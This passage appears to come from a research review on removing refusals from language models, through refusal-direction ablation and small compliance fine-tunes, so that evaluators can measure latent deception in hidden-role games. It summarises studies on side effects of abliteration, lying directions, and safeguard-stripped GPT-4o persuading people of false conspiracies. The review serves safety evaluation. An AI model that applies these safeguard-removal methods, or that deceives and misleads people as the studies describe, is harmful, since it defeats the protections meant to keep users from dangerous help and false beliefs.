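Another of their results is hard to reconcile with this account. On a common pool of requests that the models had originally refused, deleting the main safety direction turned only 12.5% of refusals into answers in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. Deleting a direction averaged over a mixture of all 11 sets raised those figures to 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. If safety refusals really had collapsed, deleting the safety direction should probably have produced more answers. The pool may have contained few safety-related requests, or the vectors may have been poor, since Arditi and colleagues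 had much more success with the same Qwen model. Both results suggest that deleting a direction derived from one type of request doesn't reliably remove every type of refusal.

Some remaining refusals aren't failures of the method, because the model isn't withholding anything it could provide. Its reply may be a request for missing information or an accurate statement that it can't open an attachment.

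A model playing a hidden-role game could refuse for several of these reasons. It might treat lying as harmful, say that it is an AI with no secret allegiance to hide, or say that the instructions don't give it enough information. Only the first closely resembles refusing the harmful requests usually used to compute the refusal direction. A direction computed from several kinds of refusal, or from examples that include refusals in games, would be a better starting point.

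### Refusal as a cone

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) also challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. They searched directly for vectors with two properties, rather than relying on averages. Adding more of the vector had to make refusal steadily more likely, and deleting it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. They found many such vectors in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families.

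Some of these vectors form a cone. Take a few perpendicular vectors b₁, …, bₙ and combine them as

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ

where no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. With two vectors this gives a wedge, like the area between the hands of a clock at three. Wollschläger and colleagues trained the cone so that every direction inside it would have the two refusal properties. Negative values are excluded because they could cancel out the effect.

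Perpendicular directions often affect each other, because deleting one at an early layer can change how strongly later layers write another. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, representational independence, under which intervening on one direction must leave the other unaffected. They found several refusal directions that met this standard, which they take as evidence of more than one mechanism for refusal.

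Deletion may still work, because if deleting any one vector in the cone is enough to stop refusals, an evaluator needs only one. Refusal would then depend on all the directions in the cone, and the others could not make up for a deleted one.

The cone matters more for interpreting the results. Two evaluators could delete different vectors, both stop the model refusing, and still get different deception scores because one vector overlaps more with honesty. The vectors that Wollschläger and colleagues found by search disturbed the model's other behaviour less than the difference of averages did, which shows that the choice matters. An evaluator could run the game with several refusal vectors. If deception rises by a similar amount each time, the loss of refusal is a more likely explanation than a quirk of one vector.

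### Models that reason first

Many current models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. This gives them more chances to arrive at a refusal, and deleting the refusal direction seems to work less well on them. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) covers four open reasoning models, three of which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model.

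For each of 1,946 requests, researchers generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers to the same request did overall, so the reasoning helped determine whether the model refused. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the imitating models, the opening sentence could determine whether the model refused. On one request, two openings with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety policies, the decision formed more gradually.

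Yamaguchi and colleagues then derived refusal directions, either from the end of the prompt or from the chain of thought, and deleted them. Harmful compliance rose in all four models, but less reliably than in models that answer straight away. General reasoning scores also fell, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models.

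That is a particular problem in deception games, where a player has to remember who said what and work out which lies are still plausible. Reasoning models do much of this in the chain of thought. If an altered model stops refusing but also reasons less well, it could try to deceive more often but succeed in a smaller share of its attempts, and its overall score might hardly change. The evidence comes from only four models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, so it is hard to say whether frontier models would respond the same way.

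### Refusals that become deflections

Deleting part of what drives refusal can leave a model that no longer refuses but still doesn't do the task. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found signs of this in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then switched off the 250 features most associated with a given kind of request, rather than deleting the refusal direction itself.

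A judge model sorted the replies to 20 harmful requests and 20 questions about the model being tested, such as "What is your system prompt?" Before the change, Gemma refused 13 of the questions about itself and deflected the other seven. Afterwards it refused eight, deflected ten and gave some other kind of reply to two, so most of the lost refusals became deflections.

This happened less often with harmful requests. The model had refused all 20, and it still refused 14 after the researchers switched off the matching features. Of the other six responses, one was a deflection and five were neither refusals nor deflections. When the researchers intervened near the end of the network instead, three of the five lost refusals became deflections. These counts are very small, but they show that searching for refusal phrases can be misleading. On the questions about the model itself, the refusal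 rate measured by phrases fell from 100% to 35%, while the judge's compliance score rose by only 0.20 on a 0-to-5 scale, which could easily be chance.

Deflection and silence can also be tactics in a deception game. If open refusals drop after the deletion, an evaluator should check what replaced them and count a response as attempted deception only if the model tried to create or protect a false belief.

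A model that refuses to reveal its system prompt is keeping a secret, which is most of what a player must do in a hidden-role game. If deleting refusals also weakened that habit, the altered model might give away its role more easily and score worse as a deceiver. Khindkar and Povarova saw little extra disclosure, so for now this is only a possibility to watch for.

### Whether reluctance to lie uses the same direction

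Deleting the refusal direction would be ideal for evaluators if the same mechanism made a model refuse to lie and refuse to help with a crime. The defamatory article suggests the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism in some cases, but other work finds separate directions for harmfulness and for lying, so there is no reason to assume they always do.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied cases where three models had wrongly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the request, the models' activations mostly clustered by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, just before the reply, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. A model could apparently represent a request as harmful and still comply.

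To test this causally, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request, the expected answer is no. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while pushing along the refusal direction left it at no. This shows that the two directions have different effects, but the second result doesn't prove that the model's judgement of harm stayed the same, because "no" is also a way of refusing.

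If the same holds in games, a model without its refusal direction may still represent its assigned lie as wrong. Zhao and colleagues also found that certain jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) lowered the refusal signal without fully changing the harmfulness signal. A model in that state might accept the Impostor's role and then lie half-heartedly. Nobody seems to have tested for this, but the possibility is a reason to measure how often attempted lies succeed as well as how often the model attempts them.

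Researchers have also found directions that can make a model lie more or less, including one reported in *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025). Pushing a model along that direction toward lying lowered its honesty rate to 0%, with little effect on tasks that didn't involve deception. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens, reduced lying to about the rate of ordinary factual errors.

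Even lying may involve more than one direction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) derived separate directions for deception that a prompt asks for and deception that arises without such a request. A judge model rated how much the steered model fabricated. The rating rose from 6.2 to 84.8 with the best direction for instructed deception, but only to 47.8 with the best one for spontaneous deception. With random directions, it stayed between 3.4 and 7.4. An assigned Impostor's deception is closer to the instructed kind. The prompt for the informed player in Four Bridges never mentions lying, so that player's deception is closer to the spontaneous kind, and evidence about one kind may not apply to the other.

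We can't tell from the existence of a lying direction which mechanism makes a model decline an assigned lie. The mechanism plausibly depends on how the model declines. When a model says it can't help deceive someone, it is probably using its ordinary refusal mechanism, and deleting the refusal direction should help get it to lie. When it keeps playing but tells the truth, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did when asked about its allegiance, a preference for honesty seems more likely, and the deletion might change nothing. The honesty steering in Four Bridges fits this guess, since it eliminated deception where the model had no assigned lie to refuse.

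### Measuring the overlap

An evaluator could derive a direction for reluctance to lie by comparing a model's activations when it declines a deceptive role with those when it accepts one, and then calculate that direction's cosine with the refusal direction. If the cosine is c, deleting the refusal direction shrinks the reluctance direction to √(1 − c²) of its length. In the earlier toy example, the vector (1, 0) had a cosine of 0.6 with r̂, and deletion turned it into (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8. A cosine of 0.5 would leave 87% of the length, so moderate overlap could leave most of the reluctance in place.

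It is also easy to overestimate the overlap between directions. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared directions for lying and for sycophancy, which is agreeing with users even when they are wrong, and found cosines of 0.44 to 0.73 in six models. When the researchers recalculated the cosines 500 times with shuffled data, the top 5% of results began at 0.30 to 0.50, depending on the model. All six real cosines were above their model's threshold, but Llama-3.1-8B's was above it by only 0.06. A cosine of 0.4 between the directions for refusal and reluctance to lie might therefore mean very little.

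The role a game assigns could affect refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found that a direction for a persona pointed slightly away from the refusal direction, with cosines of −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. Random vectors gave cosines within 0.05 of zero, but they are a much easier baseline to beat than shuffled data. If a game role acts like that persona, it may weaken refusal before anyone alters the model. This might help explain why unmodified models lie so readily in games.

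Arditi and colleagues measured how strongly the refusal direction was present in a small Qwen model. The measurement was high for harmful instructions, but fell to about the level of harmless ones when they appended text designed to defeat refusals. An evaluator could easily take the same measurement at the start of a game, for the deceptive role and for an honest one. If both are equally low, there is probably little refusal of that kind to delete.

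A direction can accompany a behaviour without controlling it, so evaluators need to intervene on the direction as well as read it. *Rift* (2026) found a direction that distinguished lies from honest answers well across several models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, adding it didn't produce coherent lies, and subtracting it from a lying model didn't restore the truth in any of eight cases. The model and the test were both tiny, and the result conflicts with the steering results above.

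Adding the refusal direction during a game would be a poor test of whether reluctance to lie shares a mechanism with refusal of harmful requests. It makes models refuse almost everything, so they would stop lying either way. Deleting the direction is more informative, as long as the model often refuses without the deletion. The bidding game leaves almost no room for lying to increase, since GPT-5 made false claims in 94% of sessions. False Claim, the task of writing misleading evidence, is a better candidate because some models often decline it. If deleting the usual harm-based direction raised the attempt rate there, and deleting a random direction didn't, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism. If the rate rose only after deleting a direction derived from declined lies, the mechanisms would be largely separate.

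## What else changes when the refusal direction is removed

An evaluator who deletes the refusal direction wants to remove the model's refusals and change nothing else. If the deletion also makes the model bolder, worse at reasoning or less careful about facts, its deception score could change too. Several researchers have looked for such side effects, but none measured deception, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

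### A task with nothing to refuse

Side effects are hard to isolate on a task that the original model often refuses, because losing the refusals changes the results by itself. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, avoided this problem by using stock-market calls. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and bet on whether a share would go up or down. Each of the four models made five calls per week on each of 60 Warsaw Stock Exchange companies for 18 weeks, which gives 5,400 calls per model and 21,600 in total.

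The models were the original and ablated versions of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B. Both ablated versions came from huihui-ai. Before each call, all four models read the same briefs from four analysts and the same debate transcript. The two original models never refused in 10,800 calls, so ablation had no refusals to remove. Any consistent difference between an original and its ablated version must therefore be a side effect of the ablation, or of something else in how huihui-ai produced the ablated version.

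The ablated models bet on a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points in Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Both versions read the same evidence, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market can't explain it. Fafuła had registered this prediction before collecting any data, but the findings on confidence and wording are exploratory.

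Each model also rated its confidence in every call from 0 to 1. Average confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. Fafuła emphasizes this difference, arguing that if ablation simply made models speak more freely, confidence should have risen in both. The evidence from Gemma is weak. The share of its calls with a confidence of 0.60 or lower grew from 16% to 30%, but the average would fall by about 0.008 if one call in seven dropped from 0.65 to 0.60. It seems safer to say that Qwen became clearly more confident while Gemma's confidence barely changed.

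With each call, the model had to write a short "confession" about what might be wrong with that call. When the refusal direction was removed, explicit words of risk or uncertainty fell from 3.68 to 2.73 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen. Concessions such as "although" became more common, and the confessions grew by four to seven words on average. The ablated models didn't act any more or less decisively. In all four models, the five calls for the same company and week agreed in 91% to 95% of cases.

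The models showed no skill at picking shares, and none of them beat buying the shares and holding them. Among the larger companies, ablated Gemma earned 0.57% a week when the market rose and lost 0.61% when it fell, while the original stayed close to zero in both. We'd expect this from a model that just bets on rises more often. Because the market rose in 12 of the 18 weeks, someone who looked only at total returns might have wrongly concluded that ablation had uncovered an ability to trade.

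### How far the stock-market result reaches

The study is a single-author draft that covers one task, one language (Polish) and one source of ablated models. Fafuła acknowledges that the extra optimism could be a more general cheerfulness unrelated to finance.

Problems with a model's prompt template or compression can also be mistaken for effects of ablation. huihui-ai's Gemma came with an outdated prompt template that garbled the model's instructions. Fafuła noticed this by comparing the prompts token by token, then discarded the run and repeated it with the right template. An earlier pilot compared two versions compressed by different software, and ablation seemed to remove low-confidence calls. With clean copies, Gemma's low-confidence calls increased. An evaluator who downloads an ablated model for a deception game could run into either problem without noticing.

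Fafuła also didn't test deleting a random direction, so the optimism might come from disturbing the weights at all rather than from losing the refusal direction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes that comparison for a different side effect, a change in how well a model detects a concept inserted into its activations. Deleting the refusal direction improved detection, net of false alarms, in all five models tested. The largest gains ranged from 14.6 points in OLMo-3.1-32B to 58.2 in Gemma3-27B. Deleting a random direction of matched size mostly gave no improvement.

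So at least one side effect is specific to the refusal direction, and it looks like a gain in ability. It may also come partly from removing refusals, as ablation is meant to do. Chat models often deny having inner states, and this habit may have suppressed "yes" answers in the original models. Joad and colleagues found that models have a distinct kind of refusal for requests that treat them as people, and ablation might have removed something similar here.

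### Losses in arithmetic and reasoning

The side effects of ablation on a model's abilities depend heavily on the method. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, ran several publicly available tools on models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. For three of the models, Young compared scores before and after ablation on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. One tool searched automatically for a good edit, and the other two edited the model in a single pass.

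| Model | Original | Search-based tool | Single-pass tool 1 | Single-pass tool 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 48.3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% | 70.5% |

Yi's score fell 18.8 points with the search-based tool, far more than sampling noise could produce. Most of the other changes are too small to distinguish from noise. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, no tool changed any model's score by more than 1.6 points.

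Two tools left Yi's arithmetic roughly unchanged, so the loss in arithmetic probably has more to do with the particular edit than with the overlap between arithmetic and refusal that Young suggests may exist inside the model. However, Young's main results give refusal counts only for the search-based tool. The single-pass tools might have preserved arithmetic partly by removing fewer refusals, so a fair comparison would match the tools on how many refusals remain.

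Ablation can hurt other abilities more than arithmetic. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) ablated a 20-billion-parameter model at increasing strengths. Its score on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark, never changed significantly. But under the strongest ablation it lost 14.6% of its original score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, which an evaluator who checked only arithmetic would have missed. When the researchers read answers that had gone from right to wrong, they found that the reasoning was as long as before but more often mistaken.

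### Careful and crude edits

Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* reports the widest spread of results. One person tested twelve edited versions of the same Google model, ten of them full ablations and two using small adapters. Nobody appears to have checked the results independently, but the comparisons are useful because every version took the same tests. The table shows the original model and three of the ablations. MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge and reasoning, and "finished only" excludes problems on which the model was still reasoning when it reached its length limit.

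| Version | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K, all problems | GSM8K, unfinished | GSM8K, finished only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0% | 82.0% | 7.6% | 88.7% |
| A careful edit | 49.8% | 81.3% | 8.0% | 88.3% |
| huihui-ai's edit | 44.4% | 66.9% | 24.0% | 88.0% |
| The most damaging edit | 27.6% | 53.1% | 38.2% | 86.0% |

The careful edit barely lowered scores on these tests, while the most damaging one nearly halved the MMLU-Pro score. The most damaging edit also removed fewer refusals, producing a model that complied with 67% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the careful edit.

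huihui-ai's edit matters most here because the same publisher made the ablated models in Fafuła's study. It altered fewer of the model's weight matrices than any other ablation, yet it did more harm than most. If huihui-ai's other edits are similar, the optimism in the stock-market study may partly reflect a rough edit, and a more careful ablation of the same models might shift their outlook less. The two studies used Gemma models of different sizes, so this is only a suspicion.

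Abliterlitics concludes that huihui-ai's version can still do the arithmetic but more often repeats its reasoning until it reaches the output limit. That fits its nearly unchanged score on the problems it finishes, though those may be the easier ones. For a model playing a game, failing to finish a turn is as bad as making a wrong move.

Average scores can also hide a narrow loss. One ablated version scored higher than the original on arithmetic and nearly the same on everyday common sense, but fell 16.9 points on a test of recognising sarcasm. This is only one subtask in one version. Still, a player who misses sarcasm could easily misread suspicious opponents, and few evaluators would think to test this skill.

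### The drop on TruthfulQA

Removing the refusal direction most consistently lowers scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses correct answers over popular misconceptions about subjects like health, law and politics. Arditi and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores fell after ablation in every model they highlighted, while scores on three other benchmarks mostly held steady. The losses were 1.0 point in Llama-2 70B, 1.4 in Qwen 72B, 2.3 in Llama-3 70B, 2.4 in Gemma 7B and 3.5 in Yi 34B.

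Later tests showed the same pattern, often with larger losses. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports a drop of 7.1 points, while three other benchmarks changed by at most one point. All twelve edited versions in Abliterlitics' comparison scored lower on TruthfulQA, with drops ranging from 1.6 points for one of the adapters to 17.2 for the most damaging ablation. huihui-ai's edit lowered the score by 14.3 points.

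Arditi and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's topics are close to those that models refuse, because its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. Training a model to avoid conspiracy theories also makes it more likely to reject the false answer, and ablation may remove that effect. If so, the ablated model endorses familiar falsehoods more readily without having lost any knowledge. The steady scores on general knowledge fit this explanation but don't prove it.

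An unreviewed forum post from July 2026 offers similar evidence. It reports that false claims appeared in 30.6% of an ablated Qwen model's free-form answers to TruthfulQA questions, compared with 18.6% before ablation. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, separated true statements from false ones about as well as before. The post carries a moderation notice and nobody seems to have replicated it, so it deserves little weight.

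Although a model may repeat more myths after ablation and so score lower on TruthfulQA, it may also report unpleasant facts more faithfully. In the study of criminal-law courts, a model summarised cases that often involved disturbing offences. The researchers flagged 12.3% of the original model's summaries for sanitising the material, but only 3.7% after ablation. The original model sometimes left out crucial details of the offence that the ablated version kept.

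### Why a low KL divergence can miss these changes

People who ablate models often check for damage with KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved. If P(i) is the original model's probability for token i, and Q(i) is the ablated model's, then

KL = Σ P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i))

where the sum runs over every possible token. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. Young and Abliterlitics both measured it on the first token of the replies to 100 harmless prompts, and Young treats a value below 0.1 as excellent preservation.

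A low KL divergence is weak evidence that a model has kept its abilities. In Young's tests of the search-based tool, DeepSeek had a KL divergence of 0.043 and lost 4.5 points in arithmetic, while Mistral had 0.317 and lost 0.15 points. FitzGerald and colleagues tested an ablated Gemma 3 12B that had a KL divergence of 0.10 and lost an average of 12.3% of its original score across seven general benchmarks, including 27.8% on GPQA Diamond and 17.1% on TruthfulQA. One version of their own 20-billion-parameter model had a KL divergence of 0.43 but lost an average of 2.3%. A very high value is still a useful warning, since the most damaging edit in Abliterlitics' comparison had the highest KL divergence, at 2.28.

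Part of the problem is that a harmless request for a recipe or a summary gives the model no reason to lie, bet or weigh up a conspiracy theory. If ablation changes behaviour only when the model has such a reason, the probabilities on ordinary prompts can stay almost the same.

Measuring KL divergence only at the first token misses even more. In the stock-market study, every reply was a structured record containing the bet, so the original and ablated models presumably began nearly every reply with the same punctuation mark. The KL divergence at that token would be close to zero even if the models placed different bets. The same problem arises with lies in a game, since a true alibi and a false one can both begin with "I was in the".

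Even at the right token, a large change in behaviour can produce a small value. Suppose a player is about to name a room, and the original model gives the true room and a false one 50% each. After ablation, the false room has a probability of 62%. Then

KL = 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.62) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.38) ≈ 0.03

which would pass as excellent, although the model now lies 12 points more often. (The 12-point shift in Gemma's stock bets would probably give a larger value at the token where it placed the bet. Gemma nearly always repeated its answer for a given company and week, so the shift must have come mostly from complete reversals on some shares, and KL divergence penalises those heavily.)

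Averaging over prompts can also hide large changes on some of them. For huihui-ai's edit of Gemma 4 12B, Abliterlitics found a mean KL divergence of 0.84 but a median of 0.08, so a minority of prompts accounted for most of the change. If the test set had left those prompts out, the measured change would have been much smaller.

Some tools, including the search-based one in Young's comparison, also choose their edit by minimising KL divergence. A low value from such a tool partly confirms that the search worked, so it is weaker evidence that the edit did no damage elsewhere. Measuring KL divergence over whole replies to the game's own prompts would be more informative, but it still couldn't separate wanted changes from unwanted ones, since a successful ablation is supposed to change those replies.

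### How side effects could move a deception score

The effect on deception scores is a matter of inference, and the side effects pull in different directions.

Ablation seems to make models use words like "may" less often, which could help them lie. An Impostor who says "I was in the storage room" will probably convince more people than one who says "I think I may have been in the storage room". A model that is more optimistic about its chances might also attempt lies it would have thought too risky before. But the ablated models in the stock-market study explained themselves at greater length, and longer explanations give the other players more to check.

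Weaker reasoning would make a model worse at deception, especially in long games, where a slightly higher error rate on each turn can add up. A player with a 98% chance of avoiding a contradiction on each turn has about a 67% chance of getting through 20 turns without one. If the chance per turn drops to 95%, the chance over 20 turns falls to about 36%. Single-paragraph tasks like False Claim would be less affected.

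These effects could mislead an evaluator. Suppose a model attempts to deceive in 40% of runs and succeeds in half of those, for a score of 0.20 if refusals count as zero. Ablation doubles the attempt rate to 80%. With no side effects, the score would double to 0.40. If bolder assertion raised the success rate to 60%, the score would be 0.48, and the evaluator might overestimate the model's hidden skill. If poorer reasoning cut the success rate to 25%, the score would stay at 0.20, and refusals would appear not to have lowered the original score.

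The choice of opponents can also make an ablated model look better at deception, just as the rising market made ablated Gemma's results look better. Any shift towards confident talk will look like better deception against trusting opponents, but suspicious ones might punish it. A gain against only one kind of opponent could therefore be a change of style that happened to suit them.

Side effects could also inflate the count of lies. If ablation made a model less accurate, the model would make more unintentional false statements, which the auditor in the bidding game by Ying and colleagues would record as deception.

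The court summaries suggest one way ablation might lower a deception score. Models in Four Bridges often deceived by not mentioning the deadly room. If ablation makes a model less likely to omit unpleasant details, it might mention the room more often and deceive less, even though it no longer refuses anything. An evaluator who expected the score to rise could easily mistake the lower score for a lack of skill.

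## Small fine-tunes that remove refusals

An evaluator can also remove refusals with a compliance fine-tune, a brief round of further training that gets the model to carry out requests it used to refuse. Unlike ablation, which deletes one direction, a fine-tune adjusts whatever weights help the model reproduce a set of example answers, so it can also change the model's skill and manner.

Around 2023, researchers discovered that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early results. One group used 100 malicious examples to remove a model's safeguards while preserving its other abilities, and another did the same to GPT-4 with 340 examples. A third group fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama model on ordinary, harmless instructions, and both models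 gave more harmful answers afterwards.

Later work found that the effect of harmless data varies. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, and the models fulfilled more harmful requests every time, though the size of the increase varied a good deal. With the same data and settings, one Llama model fulfilled 73% or 82% of harmful requests depending only on the random seed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that harmless training can even make a model safer. A small Qwen model gave harmful replies to 27% of unsafe prompts before training on arithmetic problems and 8.5% after. An evaluator who needs to remove refusals therefore can't rely on harmless data.

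### Why a small update is enough

A simplified picture helps explain why so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with either a refusal or an answer, and let *d* be the amount by which it favours refusing. The probability of a refusal is

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The model refuses 95% of the time if *d* is 3, and 5% of the time if training lowers *d* to −3. The model could already write either kind of reply, so the training only has to change which one it starts.

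The model complies in every fine-tuning example, so the adjustments towards compliance add up. Adjustments specific to each example's topic partly cancel out, much as topic differences do when researchers average activations to find the refusal direction. The model's knowledge of chemistry or history depends on a huge number of separate associations, and training on a few dozen examples is unlikely to change most of them.

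If this picture is right, training a model on text it would have written anyway should change it very little, because that text is already probable. Fraser and colleagues ran nearly this experiment, keeping the questions from their two harmless datasets but replacing the human answers with the Llama model's own. Training on these weakened the model's refusals far less than training on the human answers did, so the damage came mostly from the content or format of the human answers.

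The picture is also too simple because refusal probably depends on more than one number, as the work on refusal cones suggests. It gives more reason to expect a model's knowledge to survive fine-tuning than to expect its skills to. Lying well in conversation depends on tone, timing and consistency, and a small amount of training can easily change a model's tone.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) report the broadest before-and-after measurements. They tested open-weight Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They removed safeguards by ablation, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and by fine-tuning on harmless data. The tests cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, so they are evidence about deception only by analogy.

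Each test has two parts. To measure compliance, Dombrowski and colleagues ask the model open-ended dangerous questions, and a judge model decides whether it complied. To measure knowledge, they give it a multiple-choice test on related but harmless material. They check which of the four answer letters has the highest probability as the model's first token, so they get an answer even from a model that would otherwise refuse.

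They estimate the model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying compliance (*a* in the earlier formula) by accuracy (*s*). The safety gap is how much this product rises when the safeguards are removed. The table shows biology results before and after the fine-tune on harmful requests, with products calculated from the rounded figures. The last column is a judge's rating of the model's written answers to harmless trivia questions.

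| Model | Compliance | Accuracy | Product | Trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.80 → 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.93 → 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.39 → 0.81 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.32 → 0.66 | 0.96 → 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.74 → 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.45 | 0.38 → 0.23 | 0.69 → 0.55 |
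| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.21 → 0.92 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.97 → 0.89 |

In every model except the smallest Qwen, compliance rose sharply and accuracy barely changed. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the original safety training suppressed the models' compliance without removing their knowledge. The fine-tune can't have taught the models much biology, since its 51 examples contain very little and accuracy didn't rise.

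The researchers acknowledge that the product is a rough measure. It relies on the assumption that a model would do as well on the dangerous questions as it does on the harmless ones. Also, a model that always complied but guessed every answer would score about 0.25, because guessing gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right.

For deception, the last column of the table is the most worrying. Llama-3.1-8B's trivia rating fell by 23 points although its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure how well a model expresses itself, which matters in a hidden-role game because players have to put everything into words. The trivia rating fell less in the largest models, by five points for Llama-3.1-405B. Ablation did better on both compliance and trivia in Llama-3.1-8B, raising compliance to 98% and lowering the trivia rating only from 0.93 to 0.92.

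Dombrowski and colleagues also report that the safety gap widens as models get larger. This is true overall, but part of the trend comes from how often the original models refused. Llama-3.1-70B already complied with 39% of the biology questions before the fine-tune, so its gap is only about 0.34, close to the 0.32 of the 1-billion-parameter model. Their plots instead show Llama-3.3-70B, which originally complied less often and has a gap of about 0.49. The smallest Qwen model rarely refused, and the fine-tune made it comply less, so its gap is negative. A wider gap therefore needn't mean that refusals were masking more knowledge in a larger model.

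The fine-tunes on harmless data are harder to explain, because not every example pushes the model towards compliance. One used 1,000 safe answers, many of them explicit refusals of harmful requests. It still raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance on biology from 0% to 86%, more than the 51 harmful examples did. Perhaps safety training is fragile enough that many changes to the weights undo some of it. The same fine-tune also reduced some of the larger models' knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on the cyber questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

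### Attempts at harmful persuasion

Persuasion is closer to deception than answering a biology quiz is, though a persuader doesn't have to lie. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) measures how often models try to persuade someone of a harmful view. One model plays the persuader, and another plays a user who starts out disagreeing. A third model judges whether each of the persuader's messages is an attempt to persuade.

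Researchers tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, before and after fine-tuning it for compliance. OpenAI doesn't release the model's weights, so they used the company's fine-tuning service. They tested both versions on five subjects that almost everyone would consider harmful, such as torture and mass murder. Depending on the subject, the original model refused in 9% to 39% of cases and tried to persuade in 48% to 91%. The fine-tuned model refused in 0% to 2% and tried to persuade in 93% to 100%.

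Even before fine-tuning, GPT-4o attempted persuasion more often than not on most of these subjects. In a separate comparison, Kowal and colleagues asked it directly for help with 100 harmful acts and it refused every time, yet it attempted to persuade a user in favour of 59 of them. Testing GPT-4o only with direct requests would therefore overstate how much refusal there was to remove, and would wrongly suggest that a persuasion score taken before fine-tuning is close to meaningless.

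Kowal and colleagues measured whether models tried to persuade, not whether they succeeded, and their judge model couldn't grade how hard a persuader was trying. When they asked persuaders to argue at different strengths on a 100-point scale, the judge did no better than chance at identifying which strength had been requested. The fine-tune might therefore have turned some refusals into feeble attempts, which the study would count the same as determined ones.

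The measured attempt rate also depends on the user model, the judge and the length of the conversation. The original model refused 28% of the harmful topics in its first message when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Five judges reading the same conversations with the GPT-4o user put the attempt rate between 56% and 65%. In longer conversations, attempts became less common as the discussion drifted. An evaluator who checked a fine-tuned model only in the opening turn of a game could overestimate how often it keeps trying.

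### Misleading real people

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured whether models succeeded in persuading people as well as whether they tried. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They rated it again after talking to a model that either promoted or debunked the theory. The models were allowed to lie, and about nine in ten of the theories were false according to an automated fact-check. A model that raised someone's belief had therefore usually made them more confident in something false, so the study came close to measuring deception.

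The first experiment used a GPT-4o from which further training had removed virtually all safeguards. The second used the standard model.

| Measure | Standard GPT-4o | Safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted to promote the theory | 97% | 97% |
| Change in belief when promoting | +11.9 points | +13.6 points |
| Change in belief when debunking | −12.9 points | −12.1 points |
| False claims when promoting | 22.8% | 26.5% |
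| False claims when debunking | 4.5% | 11.8% |

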